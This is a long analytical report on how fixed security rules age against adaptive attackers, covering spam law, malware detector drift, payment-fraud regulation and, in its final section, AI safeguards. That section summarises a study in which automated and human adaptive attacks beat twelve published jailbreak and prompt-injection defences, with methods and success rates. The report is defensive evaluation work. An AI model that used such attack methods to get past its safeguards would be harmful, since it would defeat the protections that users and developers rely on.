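Compliance with the Act depended on the sender. When staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, tested leading online retailers in 2005, 89% honoured every opt-out request. The filtering company MX Logic found that only about 3% of unsolicited commercial email complied in 2004. The retailers had reputations to protect and could be traced. Their compliance doesn't prove that the Act changed their behaviour, since the staff had no comparable test from before it.

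Spam grew from roughly 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007. This growth doesn't show whether the CAN-SPAM Act worked, because nobody knows how much spam there would have been without it. Alex Kigerl's *CAN SPAM Act: An Empirical Analysis* (2009) looked for a break in the trend, using about two million archived spam messages, and found no observable effect on volume. The Act made no difference on two of the study's three measures of compliance, and compliance fell on the third.

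Most people nonetheless saw little of this spam because filters blocked it. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *Is Email Business Dying?*, mention later reports that spam volume was shrinking, but the Act is a poor explanation for a decline that came years afterwards. Other events had large effects in the meantime. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company that served several spam networks, and worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight, then recovered over the following months.

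Spammers could break the CAN-SPAM Act without needing to find a gap in it, so outdated wording was not the main reason for its weakness. Only 24% of the spam in Irwin and Friedman's South African collection came from American addresses, and the antivirus company Kaspersky put the American share of spam aimed at Russian users in 2006 at 20%. These figures show only where the sending computer was. It often belonged to a householder who didn't know it was sending spam, while the spammer was somewhere else. Revising the Act every year would not have made spammers easier to find.

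### Banks and bulk senders

Spammers who sell things have to collect the money. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues studied three months of spam and nearly a billion web addresses, bought goods from the advertised shops, and noted which banks took the payments. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised pharmaceuticals, counterfeit luxury goods and software in the study. A spammer can replace a web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank willing to handle such sales is much harder.

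Card networks already had rules against illegal sales, and brand owners began to use them by making test purchases, identifying the merchant's bank and complaining. *Priceless* (2012), by Damon McCoy and colleagues, found that persistent complaints could cripple the businesses behind the spam. One of the people affected wrote on a forum that Visa "is burning us with napalm". The sellers adapted, for example by vetting customers to keep out test buyers, but that also put off real ones. The people enforcing the rules had to keep finding new merchant accounts, though the rules themselves didn't change. Enforcement worked because replacing each account took the sellers time and lost them sales.

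Google and Yahoo took a different approach with rules for bulk senders that began in February 2024. Google's rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail, which proves that it comes from the domain it names, and let recipients unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. They must also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%.

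Authentication alone stops impostors but doesn't stop spam. When an early version came out in 2004, spammers adopted it faster than legitimate senders did, by registering their own domains and authenticating those. The ceiling on spam complaints is a performance-based rule, and its test can't become outdated the way a fixed list of attacks can, because recipients judge new messages every day. However, a spammer can still stay under the volume threshold by spreading mail over many domains.

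Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024. That is a large improvement in compliance, but it doesn't measure how much less spam people received. Microsoft began requiring similar authentication from large senders to its consumer email services in May 2025, and Google began rejecting more non-compliant mail that November.

The security company Barracuda, working with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, estimated that AI generated 51% of the spam its systems detected in April 2025. The estimate is approximate because it relies on a classifier to tell machine writing from human writing. If spammers can reword every message for almost nothing, filters that check wording will become outdated faster, but a sender's domain and bank are no easier to replace than before. The complaint ceiling is less reliable because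 it depends on recipients recognising spam, and well-written spam may draw fewer complaints.

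## How quickly does malware detection go out of date?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. Attackers can disguise it more thoroughly than spammers can disguise an advertisement, because no victim has to read it. Researchers keep large archives of malware that record each file's date, so they can train a detector on one year's files and test it on the next year's.

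### Signatures, behaviour and learned models

A signature describes something distinctive about a known malicious file, such as a sequence of bytes. Antivirus software raises an alarm when it finds a match. Signatures are simple to use, and a match lets an analyst identify the threat. But a malware author can change a file's form without changing what the program does. A compressed or encrypted copy has different bytes on disk, so the old signature no longer matches and somebody has to write a new one.

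Behavioural detection monitors what a program does when it runs, such as which files it changes and which computers it contacts. Disguise helps less here because, as *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) points out, the operating system must receive most commands in plain form before it can carry them out. However, much behavioural detection still depends on written rules, and there are often several ways to give a computer the same instruction, so a rule may miss some of them.

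A learned model is trained on labelled examples to distinguish malware from harmless software. Many models classify a file without running it. For an Android app, they might use the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A model can recognise a variant that no signature covers if the variant is similar enough to malware in the training examples.

Uetz and colleagues took 292 detection rules from Sigma, a public collection that many organisations run over their computers' activity logs, and tried to perform the malicious actions each rule targets without triggering it. They fully evaded 110 (38%) and partly evaded 19 (7%). Another 51 looked evadable, but the team couldn't confirm it. Twelve were faulty and didn't detect the actions they were written to catch.

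Anyone can download Sigma's rules and test an attack against them in private. Its contributors revise the rules continually, but Uetz and colleagues think it is practically impossible to write rules that cover every variation of an attack. They added a learned model that looks for activity similar to what the rules describe, and it caught 70% of their 512 evasions with no false alarms in a large company's logs. The evasions were designed to get past only the rules, so the test doesn't show how well the model would work against someone trying to evade both.

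### TESSERACT and the order of time

By the late 2010s, researchers were reporting F1 scores as high as 0.99 for machine-learning detectors of Android malware. The F1 score, the usual measure, combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

*TESSERACT*, a 2019 security conference paper, showed that much of this success came from how researchers tested their detectors. They usually shuffled apps from all years together, trained on most of them and tested on the rest. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a shuffled training set nearly always includes relatives of the malware in the test. But a detector in real use has to deal with families that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Some researchers had also collected their harmless apps and their malware from different years, so a model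 could do well by recognising an app's year, for instance from system functions that didn't exist when the older apps came out.

The team sampled 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016. About 10% (12,735) were malware, in line with estimates for Android apps in general. The team counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. Leaving out the apps in between probably made detection easier.

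They then retested two well-known detectors. With shuffled data, Drebin, which uses features such as permissions, scored 0.91, and MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, scored 0.83. When they trained both on data from 2014 and tested them on data from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Over those two years, Drebin caught an average of 48% of the malware and MaMaDroid 20%.

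To summarise decay in one number, the team proposed the "area under time". If f(k) is the detector's score in month k and the test lasts N months, then

area under time = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an area under time of (0.8 + 0.6)/2, or 0.7. A detector that scores 0.7 every month gets the same result, so the measure alone doesn't show whether a detector is getting worse or is consistently mediocre. A third detector, based on deep learning, had the best area under time at 0.64, but Drebin scored higher for the first few months. The better choice therefore depends on how soon somebody will retrain the detector.

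Retraining needs new labels, and somebody has to examine each app to supply them. The team compared several labelling budgets, retraining monthly on the apps the detector was least sure about. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand, which gives the working days in this table:

| New apps labelled | Number over two years | Days of labelling | Drebin, area under time | MaMaDroid, area under time |
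|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Nine days of labelling improved Drebin more than half as much as 900 days did. But even with every label, neither detector matched its score on shuffled data.

### Frozen and retrained detectors since 2025

Later researchers have repeated the comparison with more data and newer methods. Some study continual learning, which *McNdroid* (2026) describes as learning from a sequence of tasks while retaining knowledge from earlier ones. A detector trained only on this month's malware may stop recognizing last year's, which attackers can still use.

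*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen detectors with detectors retrained quarterly on Android apps and monthly on Windows programs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar test on Windows malware, with three months of training data followed by monthly tests. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared the average accuracy of several kinds of model.

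| Test | Measure | Frozen | Retrained regularly | Retrained with 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnei and colleagues, Android | Malware caught at 1% false positives | 71.9% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| Minnei and colleagues, Windows | Malware caught at 1% false positives | 56.6% | 86.7% | 85.5% |
| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, last two months | Malware caught, aiming for 0.1% false positives | 96.2% | 99.5% | Not tested |
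| *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* | Average accuracy | 84.2% (best model) | 93.3% (worst model) | Not tested |

(The figures from Minnei and colleagues are for one type of model, a random forest, and the 10% column gives the best way of choosing which samples to label.)

Retraining helped every time, but the two Windows tests gave widely different results for how much performance a detector loses without it. Minnei and colleagues trained their detector on a single month of data. They also combined two collections that sampled files differently, so some of the apparent drift comes from the difference in sampling. Results like these can't establish a general rate at which malware detection goes out of date.

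A frozen detector can also raise more false alarms over time. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.62% in one month. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The detector caught between 70% and 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from families in the training data.

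*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest record, covering just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. The researchers trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The detector that did best at the outset missed 1.7% of malware from the training years, 50.5% from 2016 and 2017, and 64.1% from 2018 onwards, so the share it caught halved in two or three years. By the half-life formula, updating such a detector every year would keep it at nearly 90% of its original strength on average.

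The decline was uneven. F1 scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again in 2024. The last drop is hard to interpret because the data contain only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, against more than 44,000 harmless ones each year. At a false positive rate of 1.3%, the average for the later years, even a detector that caught all 23 malicious apps from 2025 would also raise about 580 false alarms and have an F1 score of around 7%.

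Labelling remains the bottleneck. *CITADEL*, a second paper by Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), puts the number of new Android malware samples at nearly 300,000 a month. Labelling a tenth of them by hand, the share that worked well for Minnei and colleagues, would keep a dozen average companies busy every day. One way to reduce this work is to let the detector label new files itself when it is confident. Minnei and colleagues tried this with no human labels at all, and on Windows the detector caught at most 52.3% of malware, less than the frozen detector. It was training on its own wrong labels, so a defence can get worse even when it is updated every month.

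Detectors updated with human labels can also fail. *CITADEL* reports that a leading detector, updated with labels from analysts, had an F1 score of 92.4% on seven years of data but only 43% on the longer *LAMDA* collection. The scarcity of recent malware probably lowers the second score, but the paper's own system reached 77.7% on the same collection, so the method of updating also matters.

### Drift without an opponent

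None of these data sets includes attackers reacting to the detector under test. Some of the drift they record comes from harmless apps, which change because developers keep adding features, as *DRMD* (2025) notes. Malware authors do adapt, and *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no product raises an alarm. But they are reacting to commercial antivirus products and probably don't know about the research detectors. A determined attacker could defeat those detectors much sooner than the scores above suggest.

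Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, simulated such an attacker, who altered malicious Android apps each month from July 2022 to December 2024 to get them past detectors retrained monthly. The changes only added material to an app. When the altered apps stayed out of the training data, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against all but one of the conventional detectors, and 64.4% of the time against the exception. These rates count only malware that the detector would otherwise have caught.

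The team then let altered apps into the monthly retraining. The attacker's success rate fell from 100% to 26% against the detector from *DRMD* and to 55% against an older deep learning detector, but stayed at 100% against Drebin.

Herzog and colleagues also built a detector whose suspicion score can never fall when someone adds material to an app. None of the simulated attacks got past it, whether or not it had been trained on altered apps. On unaltered malware, its F1 score was about a fifth lower than that of a similar detector without this protection. The protection also doesn't extend to attackers who remove or disguise code, and the study didn't test such attacks. Within those limits, this fixed property of the design worked better than monthly retraining alone.

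### Microsoft's block on internet macros

In February 2022, Microsoft announced a blunter fixed rule, under which Office would by default block macros in documents from the internet. Macros are small programs inside Office documents, and criminals had long emailed documents containing malicious ones. Wixey mentions in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage* that Microsoft briefly reversed the change in July. The block depends on where a document came from, not on what the macro does, so rewriting the macro doesn't help an attacker.

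*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security company Proofpoint, reports that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using one main type of macro fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June. Microsoft had announced a similar change for an older type in October and only began rolling out the blocks in 2022, so some attackers may have switched methods before the blocks arrived.

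Attackers moved to other kinds of file that can get around the macro block, such as disk images and Windows shortcuts. Over the same period, use of disk image files rose by more than 150% and use of shortcut files by 1,675%, according to Proofpoint figures in Information Security Buzz. Security Affairs' *Threat actors use new attack techniques after Microsoft blocked macros by default* reports a combined rise of nearly 175% for disk images, shortcuts and one type of compressed archive, so shortcut files must have started from a very low level.

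This is a clear case of displacement. The rule worked as intended, and attackers had to abandon a method that suited them. Proofpoint's figures don't show whether fewer people got malware, because that would require counting infections by every route.

### Software flaws and the race to patch them

Attackers can also get in through flaws in legitimate software, which defenders fix with a patch. *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks such attacks, counts 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day the flaw's official public record was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. For those flaws, a defender who patched within an hour of the record's publication could still have been too late to stop the first attacks. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day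 Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the record's date is an imperfect guide to when a flaw became known.

Whether attackers are getting faster depends on which flaws are counted. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws confirmed as exploited roughly doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. But VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Rapid7 counts only the more severe flaws, so both could be right.

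AI helps hostile groups write malware faster. It has also increased the supply of flaws and attack code, but its effect on the number of early attacks is less clear so far. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 pieces of exploit code in 2025, 16.5% more than the year before, and AI generated much of the increase. A lot of this AI-generated code didn't work, according to CIO Dive.

The number of recorded flaws has grown much faster. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the count for 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. VulnCheck (2026) confirmed exploitation of only 1% of the 2025 flaws, and Clubic's report puts the usual share near 1.4%. If that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws will double too, although the count of early attacks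 had not risen by mid-year.

Repairs are far behind the discovery of flaws. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported VulnCheck's review of the public ledger from Glasswing, Anthropic's project for finding flaws with AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still showed as open. Even so, finding a flaw now takes much less work than repairing it, and maintainers have to choose which to repair first. A 31-day deadline for every flaw would have been too late for the 200 or so that attackers exploited soonest in the first half of 2026, and maintainers would have spent most of their time on flaws that nobody attacks.

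## What did fraudsters do when security rules were written into law?

Payment fraud is the closest thing to a long trial of binding security rules against people who adapt. Banks have to report cash transactions, check customers' identities and refund victims. The rules can stay in force for decades, fraudsters can read them, and banks count their fraud losses every year.

### The $10,000 threshold

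Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, under rules that followed the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The threshold was public, so people with cash to hide split it into smaller deposits, often at several banks on the same day, a practice investigators call structuring.

Splitting up transactions to avoid a bank report, known as structuring, wasn't clearly a crime at first. Banks had to file the reports, and no rule required customers to deposit their money all at once, so some appeal courts threw out convictions in the mid-1980s. Congress made structuring an offence in 1986. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, then went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, which is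 much harder than proving he meant to avoid a report. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

Lawmakers took some 16 years to close an obvious gap by banning attempts to stay under the reporting threshold, and another eight to make the ban effective. They left the threshold itself unchanged. Since 1996 banks have also had to report suspicious transactions, generally from $5,000, which requires them to use judgement as well as check amounts.

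A ban on avoiding the reporting threshold catches innocent people, because a shopkeeper who banks $9,000 every Friday looks much like a launderer. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring cases in which the IRS had seized money, and found that the money came from a legal source in roughly nine out of ten cases with enough evidence to tell. Inflation also made the rule less precise, without any action by launderers. Prices have risen more than sevenfold since 1972, so a threshold meant for unusually large sums now covers many ordinary ones.

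### Chip cards and the liability shift

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief can copy it to make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so copying an old code is useless. The UK introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2006. From January 2005, the loss from a fake card fell on whichever of the bank or shop had not installed the new equipment. The same change took effect in the United States in October 2015. These "liability shifts" were card-network rules, not statutes, but shops had to accept them to take cards.

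The table gives British card fraud losses in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation. The banking industry reported the 2004 and 2008 figures at the time, and the later ones come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the industry's trade association.

| Type of card fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 169.8 | 36.9 | 4.7 |
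| Lost or stolen cards | 114.5 | 54.1 | 96.3 | 109.8 |
| Cards stolen in the post | 72.9 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Online, phone and mail-order purchases | 150.8 | 328.4 | 432.3 | 423.5 |
| Identity theft | 36.9 | 47.4 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
| Total | 504.8 | 609.9 | 618.1 | 594.9 |

PINs made stolen cards much less useful in shops, and losses from lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by £123 million between 2004 and 2008. Over the same period, losses from fake cards and remote purchases rose by £218 million, so fraudsters took more in total than before.

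Counterfeiting grew because British cards still carried a magnetic stripe for use in countries without chip readers. Criminals copied the stripe in Britain and used the duplicate abroad. UK Finance credits the decline since 2008 to chips in the UK and their later spread around the world. Losses more than halved between 2016 and 2018, just after the American change, and by 2025 they were 3% of the 2008 figure. The technology had hardly changed, but fraudsters had fewer and fewer places to use the copies.

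From 2008 to 2025, counterfeit losses fell by £165 million and remote purchase losses rose by £95 million. If fraudsters switching from counterfeiting caused all of that rise, displacement cancelled 58% of the gain. It probably cancelled much less, because people shop online far more than in 2008 and fraud would have grown with it. However, banks were also strengthening their online defences, which would hide some displacement. Relative to spending, card fraud losses fell from 8.4p per £100 in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025, based on UK Finance's figures.

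The American figures cover a shorter period and look worse. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit losses at shops with chip readers had fallen 87% since September 2015. But a Federal Reserve study found that from 2015 to 2016 in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion and remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The rise was about one and a half times the fall, although remote fraud would probably have grown that year even without chips.

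### The European Union's extra check

To protect online payments, a 2015 EU directive and detailed rules that took effect in September 2019 require "strong customer authentication", though regulators gave online card sellers until the end of 2020 to comply. Customers must prove who they are with at least two of three things: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the resulting code works only for that amount and that payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

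That much is prescriptive. But an extra check on every purchase would annoy customers and lose sales, so the rules contain exemptions. One of them lets a payment firm skip the check when its own analysis rates a remote payment as low risk, provided that the firm's fraud rate is at or below a ceiling. The ceiling falls as the payment gets larger:

| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, bank transfers |
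|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Each quarter, a firm calculates its rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type, including those that customers authenticated. A card issuer that handles €1 billion of online payments in a quarter and loses €500,000 to fraud has a rate of 0.05%, so it may skip the check on low-risk payments of up to €250. If the rate rises to 0.07% and stays there for two consecutive quarters, the firm must go back to checking everything above €100. It can regain the higher limit after one quarter at or below the ceiling.

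This is a performance-based requirement inside a fixed law. The percentages date from 2018, but a firm can change its risk model every day, and it has a commercial reason to do so because fewer checks mean fewer abandoned purchases. Like Gmail's limit on spam complaints, the test counts current attacks. The ceilings are also demanding. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts the average fraud rate for remote card payments at 0.091% in 2024. A firm with that rate could skip the check only for payments up to €100.

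The extra check seems to have worked against the fraud it was meant for. Card fraud rates fell by 40% to 60% by value in 2020 and 2021, as firms adopted the check, according to an EBA text republished by nocash.ro. The pandemic changed how people shopped in those years, so the rule may not account for the whole drop. In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) that skipped the check had twice the fraud rate of those that went through it. When the seller's payment firm was outside the area, where the check may not be compulsory, the fraud rate was about 17 times that of domestic payments.

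These comparisons are between different kinds of payment, and bank transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among those that went through the check. The EBA and ECB explain that firms apply the check to larger and riskier transfers. The card results are more persuasive because the same sorting should make exempt card payments look safer, yet those payments still have more fraud.

The EBA and ECB also suggest that fraudsters aim for payments likely to qualify for an exemption. They note that most exempt types of remote card payment have fraud rates above 0.033%, the average for all card payments. But that average includes payments in shops, which have very little fraud. The average for remote card payments is 0.091%. Payments that firms exempted as low risk had about the same rate, at 0.08% to 0.09%, and payments exempted for their small size had a slightly higher one, at 0.10%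 to 0.11%. The evidence is stronger for electronic money, such as prepaid balances, where payments exempted as low risk had a fraud rate of 0.142%, seven times the average for remote e-money payments.

### When the customer passes the check

Fraudsters could get around strong authentication more simply by persuading the customer to make the payment, because a tricked customer has the right password, phone and fingerprint.

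Fraud across the European Economic Area rose by 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion. Bank transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of that. Fraudsters obtained 74% of the transfer total by tricking payers, up from 65% in 2023. These shares imply that tricked payers lost about €1.3 billion in 2023 and €1.9 billion in 2024, a rise equal to roughly nine-tenths of the increase in all payment fraud. Other kinds of transfer fraud fell slightly. When it announced the figures, the EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication remains effective against the types of fraud that were dominant when the law came in, but that the manipulation of payers will need new measures. EU negotiators agreed the outline of a replacement law in November 2025, ten years after the directive.

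In Britain, fraudsters trick customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send to their phones, then use the codes to make a purchase or to set up the card in a digital wallet. UK Finance thinks the passcodes have still reduced the average loss, which for remote purchase fraud fell from £300 per case in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so the total loss hardly changed.

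Banks' name checks had a similar effect on scams. Before a transfer, the bank compares the name the customer has typed with the name on the receiving account. This helps when a criminal poses as the customer's solicitor and supplies new account details, but not when the customer believes in a fraudulent investment and the account belongs to the person selling it. Scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient made up more than half of British losses from payments people were tricked into making in 2020, and just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. The name check doesn't fully explain either trend, but both are consistent with what it can and can't detect. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025.

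### Making British banks pay

In October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) took a different approach to "authorised push payment" fraud, in which victims send the money themselves. It set rules for who pays for a scam and let banks decide how to prevent it. Payment firms must refund most victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, and the victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly careless, unless the customer was vulnerable, and may deduct up to £100.

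The largest change was for banks whose accounts criminals used to collect the money. Those banks had generally paid nothing, while many big banks had already been refunding their own customers under a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, describes one firm outside the code whose chief executive ordered a review after seeing how much the rule might cost. The firm introduced new machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and later reported losses about 50% below its forecast. Other firms told the evaluators that they had moved from simple limits on payment size towards checks based on the type of scam and the customer's risk.

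Frontier found that the value of scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Every bank came under the rule at once, so the evaluators had no control group. Their best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with most to lose improved most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures in one year often improve the next, so part of that pattern would have appeared without the rule. But the firms also said in interviews that they had spent money because they expected to have to pay refunds, and the two kinds of evidence together make a fairly good case.

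Some of the fraud moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international scams, which fall outside the rule, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, it offset just over half of the £73 million gain. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, also outside the rule, grew from about £59 million to £153 million. But they had been growing since before the regulator settled the policy, and Frontier's main figure already includes many of them.

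Prevention and administration cost the firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier then adds £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracts the £39 million of international losses, so the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the rule was worthwhile, because scams would probably have increased without it. That is reasonable, but Frontier couldn't measure the increase. Its calculation also leaves out the distress that victims avoided.

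Victims have got more of their money back. Frontier estimates that banks refunded 65% of the money lost to scams after the rule took effect, up from 54% before. The PSR (2026) reports that banks refunded 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026, but it counts only claims within the rule's scope. Frontier found no sign that customers became careless because they expected refunds, as banks had worried they would. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed.

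UK Finance's figures seem to contradict the evaluation. They show losses to authorised fraud rising by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that UK Finance put these losses at £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 2%.

Frontier and UK Finance differ mainly in how they date a scam. Frontier uses the date of the payment, and UK Finance uses the date the bank closes the case. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases closed in 2025 began before the rule. When Frontier counted by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sets of figures broadly agreed. The reporting delay can still explain part of the rise in early 2026, since an investment scam reported then could easily date from 2024, but it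 will be a poor explanation if losses are still climbing in 2027. Frontier's count includes only scams reported within six months, so it can't show whether investment scams, the largest category in UK Finance's figures, have fallen.

The banks' preferred remedy is to make other companies share the cost. UK Finance says 66% of these scams begin online and another 17% by phone or text, while banks alone have to refund victims. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but some of the people Frontier interviewed made the same point about incentives. A bank sees the scam only when the victim pays, and by then the victim may have trusted the fraudster for months.

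Changing the rule is slow. The regulator decided on it in December 2023, brought it into force ten months later and received the evaluation in July 2026. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules formal consultation on changes for December 2026, three years after the decision. Fraudsters could start using international payments in the rule's first week. Banks could improve their models without waiting for the regulator, but they had no duty to refund anyone whose money went abroad.

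### Retrained models and late labels

Banks look for fraud with written rules, such as a block on large payments to a new payee, and with models that learn from past cases. They rarely publish the rules, because fraudsters would read them, so direct comparisons between rules and models are scarce. A 2014 study of real card transactions by Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead compared models trained once with models updated as new transactions came in. The updated models did better, but as in the malware studies, no attacker could respond to the models under test.

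Retraining is harder for fraud than for spam because the bank learns late which payments were fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues examined this in a later study of more than 75 million card transactions over three years. Each day, investigators have time to check only a small number of the payments that the model flags, and they get answers on those quickly. The bank assumes that all other payments were legitimate unless the customer complains, which can take weeks. If the bank trains one model on everything, the many out-of-date cases outweigh the few recent ones that investigators checked, which come only from payments that already looked suspicious. The team got better results by training one model on the investigators' answers and another on the older cases, then combining their scores.

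The half-life formula can include this delay. If labels arrive L days late, a newly retrained model is already L days old in effect, so its average effectiveness is multiplied by 2^(−L/h). For a fraud pattern with a half-life of 30 days and labels that arrive 30 days late, a model retrained every week averages 46% of its original strength, compared with 92% without the delay. Retraining it every day raises that only to 49%, but getting the labels in 15 days and still retraining weekly raises it to 65%. If victims report an investment scam after 18 months, the model has about a third of its strength even with a half-life of a year, however often the bank retrains it.

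Banks never get some of the labels they need to train a fraud model. Only about half of the victims of authorised fraud ask for their money back, so many of the other half's payments enter the training data as normal. When a bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether it was a scam, so blocking payments also removes some of this evidence. Compulsory refunds should help a little by giving more victims a reason to report, but most people would first have to know about them.

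## How well do fixed AI safeguards hold against attackers who adapt?

AI developers don't have even a rough count of successful jailbreaks, so they judge a safeguard mostly by attacking it before release. Researchers have often tested their defences against a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, and many have reported stopping nearly all of them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Attackers' success rates had been near zero in the original tests of most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

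### Twelve defences, attacked again

Three of the defences change the instructions around a request. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's instruction after any untrusted text, and RPO adds an automatically optimised protective prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are classifiers that screen text. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

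The team tested only two of the twelve safeguards, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. The two problems are similar, but the difference makes most of the study indirect evidence about safeguards on weapons information.

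The team used three automated attackers and a public contest. The first attacker, which they used only on RPO, used the model's internal calculations to find effective text. The second was a language model that they trained by rewarding it for prompts that came closer to success, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. The third used a language model to keep revising its most promising attempts, for up to 800 queries. More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes.

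Automated attacks succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of attacks in a fixed test but let through 96% of the automated ones. Against Data Sentinel, attackers got the model to do the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

The table gives success rates against the other seven defences on two underlying models. The fixed attack is a single standard template.

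| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
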